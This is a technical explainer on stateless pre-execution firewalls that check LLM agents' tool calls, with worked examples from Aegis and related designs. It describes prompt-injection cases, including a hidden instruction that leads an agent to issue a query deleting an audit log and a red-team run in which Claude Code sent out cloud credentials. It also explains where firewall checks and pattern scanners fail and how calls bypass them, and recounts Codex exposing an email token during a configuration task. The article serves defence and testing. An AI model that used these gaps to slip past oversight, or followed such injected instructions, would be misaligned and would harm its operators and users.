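# Stateless pre-execution firewalls for LLM agents: how they check tool calls, what they miss and how to test them

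## What a pre-execution firewall checks and what stateless means

A pre-execution firewall is software that intercepts an AI agent's requests to use tools and, before a tool runs, allows the request, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Its tools are functions that do things such as read a record or pay a bill. A stateless firewall decides on each request using that request alone, without considering earlier ones.

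Most agent software passed the model's requests on to execution with little or no control in between, according to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026), the paper that introduced an open-source firewall of the same name.

### The agent loop and the tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the loop at the centre of an agent. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with one or more tool requests. The program runs those tools, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, usually because it has a final answer.

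The model doesn't run tools itself. It outputs a structured request that other code carries out, so a firewall can check the request before it runs. For a few tools, including web search, that code runs on Anthropic's servers and has usually finished before the developer's program receives the request, so a firewall inside that program is too late to block the call.

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, describes a customer-service agent with three tools, `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`, which it normally calls in that order. Give the same agent access to company records and supplier payments, and it has six:

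| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Returns the text of a message from a customer or supplier |
| `query_db` | Runs a query on the company's records |
| `write_summary` | Saves a short internal note about the ticket |
| `send_email` | Sends a message to any address |
| `change_payee_account` | Replaces the bank account on file for a supplier |
| `pay_invoice` | Pays an invoice into the account on file |

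Suppose the agent has read a ticket about a late refund, and the next step is a reply to the customer. The tool call could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "customer@example.com",
      "subject": "Your refund",
      "body": "Your refund should arrive within five days."
    }
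  }
}
```

The layout follows *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools. A real request also carries a block of metadata about the protocol version and the calling program. The firewall checks the two fields under `params`, the name of the tool and its arguments. Other interfaces carry the same content under different labels. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, for example, lists an `id`, a `name` and an `input`. Each tool also has a published schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts.

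### Why the model's output counts as untrusted

The JSON doesn't show why the model produced it. The user may have asked for the email, or the ticket may have contained an instruction to send it. The agent's instructions and everything else it reads go into the same stream of text, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in data it will read. The attacker can do this to the support agent by filing a ticket, without access to the model or the company's systems.

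*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their harmful result) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. The organisers treat these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because attackers could read the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. In most scenarios, though, an attempt counted only if the agent's final answer also did not mention the harmful action, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed the attack.

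A 0.5% success rate still matters because an attacker who can file one ticket can file two hundred. If each ticket succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of repetition.

Other tests give higher rates. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a language-model judge found the agent compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs on average across models, while a rule-based check found 15.4%. The scenarios differ too much from those of the competition for a direct comparison. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prompt injection remains an unsolved threat for the newest models, including the most robust ones tested.

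An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by misreading a request, inventing a fact or skipping a step. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) measured how often agents skipped a verification step that they had to complete before changing any record. With nothing to enforce the rule, an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro made 4.3% of its record-changing calls too early. When the researchers enforced the rule at the tool call itself, none of 467 record-changing calls went through early, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before (49.0% against 46.2%, a difference within statistical noise).

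So a model can be "untrusted" without being malicious. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the model is an unreliable judge of what it is authorized to do, so its output should inform the permission decision but not settle it. A firewall built on this view checks the call itself and doesn't need to determine whether a bad call came from an injection or a mistake.

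### Three places to intervene

A company worried about its support agent can act on the text that goes into the model, the tool calls that come out, or the record of what happened.

Filtering the prompt means scanning tickets, web pages and other inputs for hidden instructions before the model reads them. A good filter reduces the number of bad calls the model requests, but it cannot block a harmful email that the model requests after reading a text the filter passed. Similarly, neither an instruction that forbids emails to outsiders nor training that makes a model harder to fool can block a call once the model has requested it. Surapani and colleagues value such training as a first filter but do not accept it as enforcement, because a model follows its instructions only with some probability.

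Logging, by contrast, happens after a tool call has been attempted. A log can show an investigator that an email with customer records was sent on Tuesday, and to which address, but it can't bring the email back. Yuan and colleagues make this point about the observability platforms Langfuse and Arize, which can record a destructive database command only after the agent's software has attempted it.

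A pre-execution firewall checks the tool call after the model has requested it but before it has any side effect. A prompt filter runs before the model makes the request, and a log records the call after the mail server or the bank has acted on it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the mechanism as a blocking hook, in which the agent's software calls the policy check and waits for the answer before it runs the tool. The hook is part of the software around the model, so if an injection persuades the model to request a call, that call still has to pass the check.

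A check that runs before a tool call can stop it, but whether it does depends on the rules and on every call going through the check. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists this second condition, known as complete mediation, among the established principles of access control. The check can also be manual. The MCP specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and a person who clicks "deny" intervenes at the same point as a firewall. The main difference is volume, since few people can give real attention to hundreds of calls a day.

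### Stateless and stateful decisions

Written as a function, a stateless firewall is

f(tool name, arguments) → allow, block or hold.

The function f takes no other input. Its rules may be long, and an administrator may change them, but while they stay the same, a given call gets the same answer whether it is the agent's first or its fiftieth.

Aegis has this form at its core. In Yuan and colleagues' simplified code, the decision step reads the tool name and arguments. It returns "block" if the call violates a policy, "pending" (Aegis's word for hold) if the call violates no policy but has a high enough risk level, and "allow" otherwise. While a call is pending, the agent pauses and the software checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has decided. In one of the paper's examples, a `send_email` call contains a Social Security number and a card number in the body.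 The caption describes the request as allowed, but the printed response is "pending", so the email would wait for a reviewer.

Most checks in f use one of two methods. Content scanning searches the text of the arguments for signatures, which are fixed patterns that match known forms of attack. Schema validation checks that the arguments have the declared names, types and permitted values.

The firewall therefore allows any sequence of calls that f allows individually, in any order and with any number of repetitions. It cannot require a summary between the ticket and the email. It also cannot treat `pay_invoice` differently because `change_payee_account` ran a minute earlier, although both calls can be routine on their own and a theft in combination. An attack built from calls that the rules allow one by one is called a sequence attack.

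A stateful firewall bases each decision on the proposed call and a record of earlier ones. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes this. The monitor keeps a state s, which holds the information its policy needs about the situation so far. For a proposed call t, it computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), and a rule Π maps s′ to allow or block. If Π allows the call, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state; otherwise the monitor keeps s. A stateless firewall is the special case in which Δ does not depend on s, so the decision depends on t alone.

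A stateful check may need only one bit of state. The verification rule that stopped all the early calls in the DeepSeek test records only whether verification has succeeded. No function of the call's name and arguments could replace it, because the same call is wrong before verification and right afterwards. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Sapien* that the valid actions in multi-step tasks often depend on what the agent has already done and learned.

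Some systems fall between the two definitions. Aegis, for instance, also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute. This requires keeping a count, which is a form of state: the 101st request fails, but an identical request a minute later would pass. The counter records only the number of calls, so it doesn't distinguish a minute of `read_ticket` calls from a minute of `pay_invoice` calls.

A separate count for each tool holds more information. If the counts cover the current session, they can show that an account change came before the payment under review, and a firewall that acts on this is stateful in the strict sense. But the counts don't record the order of the earlier calls. Suppose the company requires an email to the supplier after any account change and before the next payment. One `change_payee_account` call and one `send_email` call produce the same counts in either order, so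 the counts can't show whether the email came after the change, as the rule requires.

Dang says that Aegis keeps a statistical baseline of event frequencies but does not constrain the sequence of calls within a session. The Aegis paper describes only the rate limiter and lists anomaly detection as future work. In both descriptions, the order of calls does not affect the decision, so Dang's classification of Aegis as stateless is reasonable. The classification matters because his paper uses Aegis as the stateless baseline for evaluating a stateful design.

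A firewall that stores history is still stateless if its decisions don't use that history. Aegis writes every decision to an audit trail in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before. This keeps the full order of calls on disk, but the decision code never reads it. A human reviewer can still use the history, because the Aegis dashboard groups calls by session and the reviewer can check earlier calls before approving a held payment. A stateless firewall that can hold calls for review can therefore catch some sequence attacks, provided that its rules hold the right call and the reviewer checks the earlier ones.

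"Stateless" also has a second meaning in this field. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so each request is sent on its own and any copy of a server can answer it. A firewall on an MCP connection can still remember earlier calls, so the label "stateless MCP support" doesn't indicate whether a product does.

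## Putting the check in the path of every tool call

A firewall can only stop the calls that reach it. Developers can put the check in the library that receives the model's replies, in the agent framework just before it runs a tool, or in a proxy in front of the tool servers, but each position leaves some calls unchecked.

### Where to intercept a call

Aegis mainly uses the first position. It patches the SDK, the library through which a program communicates with a model. The developer imports Aegis and adds one line, which changes the SDK in memory when the program starts. From then on, Aegis receives each tool request in the model's reply before the program can act on it. Yuan and colleagues list 14 supported frameworks: nine for Python, four for JavaScript or TypeScript, and one for Go. The Go version takes more than one line, however. Yuan's Go example in *I built an open-source firewall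 for AI agents* wraps a single tool function by hand, so any function the developer forgets to wrap runs without a check.

A patched SDK covers nearly every tool the model can request through it, whether the tool is a local function, a shell or a remote server. The exceptions are tools such as web search that run on the model provider's own servers. Yuan and colleagues' README describes an HTTP proxy for agents whose code the developer can't change. The developer points the agent at a local address instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and the proxy reads the tool requests in the model's replies as they pass through.

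A framework hook acts later, when the agent's software is about to run the tool. *Before the Tool Call* lists hook points in production use for five frameworks, including `PreToolUse` in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), `on_tool_start` in LangChain and a decorator in CrewAI. The hook works regardless of which library delivered the model's reply, but only if the framework calls it every time. The paper lists this among its trust assumptions. Hooks also differ in scope. The one listed for the code editor Cursor, `beforeShellExecution`, runs before shell commands and may not cover file edits.

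The third position is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. Microsoft takes this approach in its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026. The toolkit evaluates each call against written rules and allows it, denies it or asks for approval. Unlike a check on the call alone, it also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them and inspects the servers' responses before they reach the agent. But the proxy receives only MCP traffic from servers that someone has connected through it. Microsoft rates the toolkit's coverage of unregistered "shadow" servers in an agent's environment as partial. The toolkit also has adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks, so a team can combine the proxy with hooks.

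| Position | Calls it can check | What runs outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Patched model SDK | Tool requests in replies that arrive through the patched library | Calls the program makes without asking the model; other processes; unpatched libraries |
| Framework hook | Calls to the tools the hook is attached to | Tools the hook doesn't match; whatever a tool launches once it is running |
| MCP proxy | Calls to MCP servers behind the proxy | Built-in file, shell and browser tools; direct API calls; servers connected without the proxy |

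For the support agent with six tools, the choice depends on how the company built them. If `send_email` is on an MCP server but `change_payee_account` is a function in the agent's own program, an MCP proxy checks the email but never receives the account change. A patched SDK would receive both calls.

### One call through Aegis

In one sample call from Yuan and colleagues' paper, an agent that manages servers issues a shell command to delete a running copy of a service. Aegis handles the call in four steps.

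1. **Interception.** The patched SDK finds the tool request in the model's reply and extracts the tool name and the arguments.
2. **Suspension.** The SDK sends both to the gateway, a separate server that makes the decision, and stops the agent until an answer arrives.
3. **Decision.** The gateway collects all the text in the arguments, scans it for known attack patterns and checks the call against the policies. Here it finds a destructive command, rates the risk HIGH and returns "pending" with a link for the reviewer.
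4. **Release.** The SDK asks the gateway every two seconds whether a reviewer has decided. If the reviewer clicks Allow, the command runs. If the reviewer clicks Block, the program receives an error that contains the tool's name, the reason and the risk level, and the command never runs.

The gateway checks for policy violations before it considers the risk level, which gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | When Aegis returns it | Effect |
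|---|---|---|
| Allow | LOW or MEDIUM risk, no policy violated | The tool runs |
| Block | Any policy violated, whatever the risk level | The tool doesn't run |
| Pending (hold) | HIGH or CRITICAL risk, no policy violated | The agent waits for a reviewer |

A CRITICAL rating therefore doesn't block a call by itself. In another sample, an attempt to read a private key is both rated CRITICAL and blocked, and under the paper's simplified code the block must come from a policy. If an administrator removed that policy, the same call would go to a reviewer. Under the same code, Aegis allows a call that matches no pattern and violates no policy. The Open Agent Passport, the design in *Before the Tool Call*, instead denies any call to a capability that the agent's signed credential doesn't list or for which no policy exists.

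Settings can change these outcomes. The README's example turns on holding with `blocking_mode=True`, and the commands that connect Aegis to Claude Code or an MCP server take a separate blocking flag. This suggests that holding is not the default everywhere, so whoever installs Aegis should set it explicitly. The `audit_only` setting logs every call without stopping any.

The README also describes an anomaly check, absent from the paper's version, that compares each call with the agent's past behaviour, including the order in which it usually calls tools. It starts blocking only after it has recorded 200 calls. This check makes an installation stateful, so anyone who tests Aegis as a stateless firewall should record the version and settings.

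### Human review

While a call is pending, the agent runs no other tools and sends nothing to the model. The reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the reasons for the risk rating.

Aegis blocks a held call if nobody reviews it within five minutes, according to the README; the paper does not cover this case. Blocking is the safer choice, but an agent working overnight with no reviewer on duty loses every held call, including the legitimate ones. A company that runs its support agent around the clock therefore needs reviewers around the clock, or rules that hold very few calls at night.

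Too many holds also tire reviewers. Zuplo's *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (2026), a post from a gateway vendor, reports Anthropic's finding that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that people gave each prompt less attention as the number grew, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks. It responded by setting fixed limits for Claude Code, which let the agent read files and write inside its working folder but give it no network access. These limits cut prompts by 84%. A firewall can similarly let rules settle the routine cases and hold only calls such as a change of bank account, where a person can check something the rules can't.

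Not every firewall can hold a call for human review. The Open Agent Passport specifies an "escalate" outcome, but its reference implementation didn't include it when the paper appeared in March 2026. A team that needs this feature should test for it.

### Calls that never reach the check

Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against tool or API calls issued outside the instrumented client, meaning the program whose SDK Aegis has patched. For example, if a company's scheduled script pays invoices through the same bank interface as its agent, Aegis does not receive the script's calls.

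An approved tool can also act outside the firewall's view. *Before the Tool Call* cites a warning in NVIDIA's security guidance that an application loses visibility once control passes to a subprocess (a second program that the first one starts). A firewall that approves "run this script" has checked only the command line. The script may then open files and network connections, which the firewall doesn't check because they aren't tool calls.

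A hook can miss tool calls because it covers too few tools. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes a hook meant to confine a coding agent's edits to two source folders. The agent made the two edits he had asked for and the test passed, but when he looked through the tool calls, he found that neither edit had gone through his check. He had attached the hook to `write_file`, and the agent had used `apply_diff`, which also changes files. No attacker was involved, and the agent had no need to evade the check because it already had an unguarded tool for the same job. Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools, which still left shell commands unchecked.

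Alcides Fonseca ran into a larger version of this problem with Fronteira, his prototype MCP proxy. *The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026), a post on a blog written by an AI agent called Foma, quotes and summarises the conclusions he published in October 2026. Fronteira puts all of a user's MCP servers behind one login and checks each call against rules that the user writes in English and the software compiles into fixed logic. It can also track information from one server to another, so it can do more than a stateless firewall. This made little difference in ordinary use because the leading coding agents read files, browse the web, operate desktop programs and call APIs without going through an MCP proxy. Fonseca called Fronteira "useless for day-to-day security" in such an agent.

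He had already seen a real failure. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to set up Fronteira's own web deployment by copying another application's configuration. Codex changed the server's root folder in a way that exposed the access token for his email service, and spammers sent mail through his account until he noticed. Fronteira couldn't check the change because it never went through MCP. A hook on file edits might have missed it too, because editing the configuration was the task and the hook would have needed a specific rule about the server's root folder to stop this edit.

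Fonseca concluded that he could "no longer believe in MCP proxies as security boundaries for agents". He still supports logic-based rules, but wants them placed at the boundary of the agent itself and developed together with the agent software. He is one developer describing one prototype, but his reason applies to any MCP proxy used with an agent that has its own shell and network access.

It applies less to narrower agents. Willison (2026), in *MCP was always a bad idea?*, agrees that a terminal agent with unrestricted internet access has almost no reason to use MCP, since it can call APIs directly. But he argues that MCP makes it much easier to control which services a more restricted agent can reach, keep API keys away from it and log what it does. The support agent could be one of these more restricted agents. If its six tools are all on MCP servers behind the proxy, and it has no shell,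 browser or other route to the network, the proxy receives every call the agent can make.

If an agent must have a shell, the remaining protection has to come from the machine it runs on. Zuplo recounts an exercise in which Anthropic's testers tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that told it to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment would stop this, such as a block on outgoing connections that applies whatever the agent intends. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, can impose such a block on scripts and subprocesses as well. But *Before the Tool Call* points out that a sandbox doesn't enforce spending limits or lists of permitted recipients. A company whose agent has both a shell and access to payments therefore needs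 a sandbox for the shell and a firewall for the payments.

### Failing open or failing closed

The check can also fail when a call does reach it. The gateway may crash, the network may drop the request, or the policy file may be missing. A firewall that fails open lets the call through in these cases, and one that fails closed stops it.

A firewall that fails open keeps the agent working during an outage but leaves its calls unchecked, and an attacker who can overload the gateway can cause such an outage. If the firewall fails closed, the agent stops working whenever the firewall is down. The Open Agent Passport fails closed by default. An operator can switch it to fail open for development or migration, and the audit log records the change.

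AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a project unrelated to Aegis, makes a narrower exception. If the gateway is unreachable, the software on the agent's side returns a denial and the tool doesn't run. Only low-risk reads that the guide explicitly allows may continue during a failure. For the support agent, `read_ticket` could fail open, but `send_email`, `change_payee_account` and `pay_invoice` would have to fail closed. So would `query_db`, unless its database account is read-only.

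Aegis fails closed when a reviewer doesn't answer, and it treats arguments as suspicious if they are too deeply nested to scan in full. Neither the paper nor the README states what the SDK does when it can't reach the gateway, so anyone installing Aegis should find that out before relying on it.

People also notice mistakes more easily when a check fails closed. On Eisele's second attempt, his hook looked for the tool's arguments under the wrong field name, found nothing and blocked a legitimate edit, so he discovered the fault at once. The earlier gap had produced no error. But neither failing open nor failing closed affects a call that never reaches the check, so coverage needs a separate test.

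### Checking that every tool is covered

The test below needs a copy of the agent with test accounts and no real data.

1. **List every way the agent can act.** Include the tools offered to the model, the framework's built-in tools, all MCP servers, and any shell or browser. Then search the code for direct calls. A Python package that is also called Aegis, but is a separate project, has a scanner for this. In its sample output, it finds five unchecked calls in 47 files, among them a direct shell command and a raw web request. A scan of the source can't find calls that the agent composes while it runs, so the next steps are still necessary.
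2. **Block everything and try each tool.** Set the firewall to refuse all calls, then have the agent use each tool once for something harmless. Look for the effect itself: an email in the test inbox, a changed file, a new row in the database. The reply is not enough, because, as Tamasevicius, in *A2A vs. MCP*, notes, MCP can report failed work inside a response that looks successful. Any effect that occurs is a gap.
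3. **Ask for the same result by another route.** If the agent can edit a file with one tool, ask it to do so with a second tool and then through the shell.
4. **Compare the logs.** Match the agent's own record of tool calls with the firewall's record of decisions. A call without a decision went around the check.
5. **Break the firewall.** Stop the gateway and repeat the second step, then restart it and let a held call expire. Note which tools still run.
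6. **Close each gap.** Remove the tool, route it through the check, or confine it with a sandbox and network limits.

The results hold only for the setup the team tested. A framework update can add an editing tool, and a colleague can connect another MCP server, so the team should repeat the test after every such change.

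## Scanning a call's arguments for known attack patterns

The Aegis gateway extracts the text from each tool call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks. This catches familiar attacks with little computation, but it also stops some legitimate calls. Where attacks are rare, most alarms are false.

### Extracting the text

A call's arguments may be a single line of text or a set of nested lists and objects. A scanner that read only the top level would miss a harmful command three levels down. Aegis therefore searches every object and list to a depth of 32 and copies each string it finds into one flat list of up to 10,000.

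These limits stop an enormous call from tying up the gateway. On their own, they would let an attacker hide a harmful string by placing it after enough harmless ones to fill the list, so Aegis flags as suspicious any call it can't extract in full. When Yuan and colleagues tested the extractor, it found attacks nested 9 and 20 levels deep, while one at level 50 exceeded the limit and was flagged. A large legitimate call can also exceed the limits, such as an import of 2,000 spreadsheet rows with six text columns, which contains 12,000 strings.

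Extraction also discards information. In the paper's simplified code, the scanner receives the tool's name and the list of strings, without the names of the fields they came from. It therefore can't distinguish an address in an email's `to` field from one in the body. Extraction also skips numbers, so the patterns never apply to an invoice amount sent as a number. A limit on the amount needs a schema rule instead.

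### The 22 patterns

Each pattern describes a form of text, which may fit many different strings. The one for US Social Security numbers, for instance, matches three digits, then two, then four, with hyphens between them. The table gives Aegis's seven categories. The last column contains illustrations, of which only the SQL one reflects errors that Yuan and colleagues observed. (SQL is the language in which programs query most databases.)

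| Category | Patterns | What they look for | A legitimate call that could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7 | Changes to a database query that return extra data, add a second command or leak information through delays | A list of invoices that are overdue or disputed |
| Path traversal | 4 | File paths that climb out of the intended folder, including encoded forms | Reading a file in the parent folder |
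| Shell injection | 4 | Characters that chain or disguise shell commands, and commands that download from a web address | Installing software from its official site |
| Prompt injection | 3 | Phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, bypass its rules or play a role | A note that quotes a phishing email |
| Sensitive files | 2 | 14 locations that can hold account details, keys or cloud credentials | Looking up a user name in `/etc/passwd` |
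| Data exfiltration | 1 | More than 5 KB of content together with an external web address | Uploading a monthly report to an auditor |
| Personal data | 1 | 11 types, including email addresses, Social Security numbers, card numbers and access keys | A reply to a customer |

The counts understate the number of things Aegis looks for, since the three prompt-injection patterns alone combine 17 smaller ones.

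The scan also puts each call into a category such as database, file or network, and some policies apply only to one category. Aegis decides the category from the content of the arguments first, then from keywords in the tool's name, and last from any override set on the server. Content comes first because names can mislead. A developer might give a tool named `helper` full access to the database, and a malicious supplier might choose a harmless name on purpose. If Aegis relied on the name, SQL sent to `helper` would escape the database policies. But because Aegis checks content first, it might treat an email that quotes a database command as a database call.

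In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the agent to send this query to a tool called `execute_sql`:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --
```

The first command reads the table of users and the second deletes the audit log. The two hyphens turn anything after them into a comment, which the database ignores.

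Extraction is simple because the arguments contain only one string. The scan matches that string to the pattern for stacked queries, which put several commands in one request. Aegis puts the call in the database category, rates it CRITICAL and records "Stacked query: DROP TABLE" as the reason. The printed response is "block", which requires a policy violation. The call would violate the paper's read-only policy, which forbids `DROP` in any query.

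### The six false positives

Yuan and colleagues also ran Aegis on 500 legitimate calls, which included SQL queries, file reads, API requests and text processing. Aegis wrongly stopped six of them, a false positive rate of 1.2%. All six were SQL queries with an `OR` in the `WHERE` clause, the part that determines which rows the database returns.

*Identification of Flaws in the Design of Signatures for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2018) describes a common injection technique in which the attacker adds code to a query's `WHERE` clause to control whether its condition holds. For example, adding "or" and a statement that is always true makes the database return every row. An accountant who wants invoices that are "overdue or disputed" also needs an `OR`, so a loose pattern matches both queries.

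Tightening the pattern can let attacks through. The 2018 paper compares three expressions on three variants of this attack. One missed a variant. The other two caught all three variants, but the looser one carried a higher risk of false positives.

For a tool like `execute_sql`, the `OR` pattern may not be worth keeping. Web application firewalls use patterns like this to check what visitors send to a website, where a visitor has no good reason to type SQL into a field for a customer's name. But every legitimate call to `execute_sql` contains SQL, because the agent writes the whole query. An agent under an attacker's influence also doesn't need an `OR` trick to get every row, since it can leave out the `WHERE` clause. The pattern makes more sense for a tool that inserts a customer's name into a fixed query.

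Six errors in 500 calls are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rate also depends on what the agent does. If 100 of the 500 calls had been SQL queries, the rate among those would have been 6%, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how many were.

Even a rate of 1.2% adds up over a long task. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop in a 20-call task is

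1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 21%.

Across the confidence interval, the result ranges from about 10% to 41%. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a stateless firewall returns the same result for the same query. If the support agent lists tickets that are "open or waiting" every morning, Aegis may block that query each time, while an agent that doesn't write SQL may never have the problem.

Wrongly blocking an action doesn't always make the task fail. *AgentBouncer* (2026) introduces a defence that checks system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system. The defence wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.42% of legitimate tool calls, almost three times Aegis's rate, but only 0.25% of legitimate tool calls failed as a result. About 79% of the false positives were denied attempts to open `/etc/passwd`, and the programs could carry on without it.

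Aegis stops the whole tool call, so the agent gets no result unless a reviewer approves the call or the agent finds another way. Its 1.2% could disrupt more work than AgentBouncer's 3.42%. Comparing the two would require the benign task failure rate (the share of legitimate tasks that fail because the firewall stopped a call they needed), which Yuan and colleagues don't report.

### Rare attacks and many alarms

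Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, 10 of them are attacks, and the firewall catches all 10. At a false positive rate of 1.2%, it also stops about 1,200 of the 99,990 legitimate calls. A reviewer would then find an attack in fewer than 1% of the alarms.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in systems that watch computer networks for intruders. People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare the event is. Bayes' theorem takes both into account:

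P(attack | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of calls that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the firewall catches and f is the false positive rate. In the example, p = 0.0001, d = 1 and f = 0.012, which gives 0.8%. Since d is already at its maximum, only a lower f can improve the result:

| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 calls | Share of alarms that are attacks |
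|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | About 1,200 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 50% |
| 0.001% | About 1 | 91% |

Axelsson's example assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that flagged all 20 would still need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that even detectors built on fixed rules could reach a rate that low while catching at least half of the intrusions.

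The figure of 10 attacks is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. If 1,000 of the 100,000 calls were attacks, about 46% of the alarms would be real. A firewall's alarms can therefore be nearly useless in a quiet month but quite informative during an attack campaign.

A person also has to review the alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, assumes that a security analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, reviewing the 1,210 alarms in the example would take about 100 hours. A tool call may be quicker to judge than a network alert, but the reviewer still has to meet Aegis's five-minute limit.

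Axelsson believed that operators who saw so few real alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. The fatigue among Claude Code users is similar, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts their approval rate even higher, at 97%. A reviewer who approved every alarm in the example would be right more than 99% of the time but would let all ten attacks through.

Adding more patterns can make matters worse. Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, tested ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall, with a standard set of rules against SQL injection. ModSecurity adds up a severity score for each rule that matches and blocks the request if the total passes a threshold. The researchers compared its settings at a false positive rate of 1%:

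| Rules switched on | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 20 | 92.50% |
| 51 | 75.45% |
| 58 | 68.55% |
| 60 | 68.55% |

The extra rules matched legitimate requests too. To keep false positives at 1%, the threshold had to rise, so more attacks fell below it. But when Scano and colleagues replaced the hand-set scores with weights learned from data, the larger rule sets caught over 99% of attacks at the same false positive rate. Some rules received a weight of zero, and a few could lower a request's score. The training and test requests came from the same collection, however, so the 99% may not hold for new kinds of attack.

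Half of the requests in that test were attacks. With that mix, about 99% of the alarms from ModSecurity's best setting would be real. With 10 attacks in 100,000 requests, less than 1% of its alarms would be real. Erbacher warns that test data for intrusion detection often contains far more attacks than real traffic does, so a buyer should ask for the false positive rate and apply it to their own volume of calls.

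He also argues that researchers should study false positives by kind, as they do with successful detections. Yuan and colleagues did this and found that all six false positives came from one pattern, which a team can change. But even if the change removed all six, zero errors in 500 calls would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or 600 false alarms per 100,000 calls. The team would also need to test the change on new calls, since it used these 500 to find the fault.

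### What the text of a call can't establish

Better patterns would still leave some questions open, such as who authorised the action, because the answers aren't in the text. A `change_payee_account` call contains a supplier's name and an account number, whether the supplier or a fraudster asked for the change. None of the 22 patterns describes a fraudulent bank account, and nobody could write one that did, because a fraudster's account looks like any other.

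The text of a call is also not enough to determine whether data is sensitive in context. In one of the paper's samples, Aegis allows a query for the names and email addresses of up to 50 customers and rates it LOW. The query contains no personal data, but its result does. Allowing the query may be fine if the agent is emailing those customers, but may lead to a serious leak if the agent then posts the list on a public page.

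The personal-data pattern can also match harmless calls. Every `send_email` call contains an email address, which is one of the 11 types. In the paper's samples, personal data is rated HIGH severity, which is enough to hold a call, although each of those samples also contains another type of data. A team should therefore test a plain reply to a customer before it turns on holding. The printed pattern for card numbers accepts any run of 13 to 16 digits without checking whether it could be a real card number, so a 14-digit invoice number would match. The personal-data pattern would miss confidential information written in ordinary words, such as a plan to close an office.

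Third, attackers can express the same intent in other words. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of a Cisco scanner that searches MCP tool descriptions for hidden instructions. One of the scanner's rules matched only certain phrases, and the test descriptions worded the same kind of demand differently. The paper concludes that the scanner encodes patterns from published attacks and doesn't detect the class of attack.

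Overall, the scanner missed 615 of 731 malicious sessions, or 84%. Wording explains only some of these misses, because 52 of the 82 malicious server versions in the test changed what the server did without changing its description, so no scan of the description could have caught them. Aegis scans arguments instead of descriptions, but its prompt-injection patterns also depend on familiar phrases. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants, but they didn't measure how many, because their test suite contained only 48 known attacks, all of which Aegis blocked.

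Detectors that learn from examples have similar problems. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examines the errors of one such detector. Of its false positives, 30% were technical instructions, 26% were discussions of security or software platforms, and 20% contained trigger words with several meanings. The detector also missed attacks that looked like ordinary meeting confirmations. The support agent could cause a false positive when a customer forwards a phishing email and asks whether it is genuine. If the agent quotes the email in its `write_summary` note, the note may match a prompt-injection pattern.

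### When the agent needs the suspicious text

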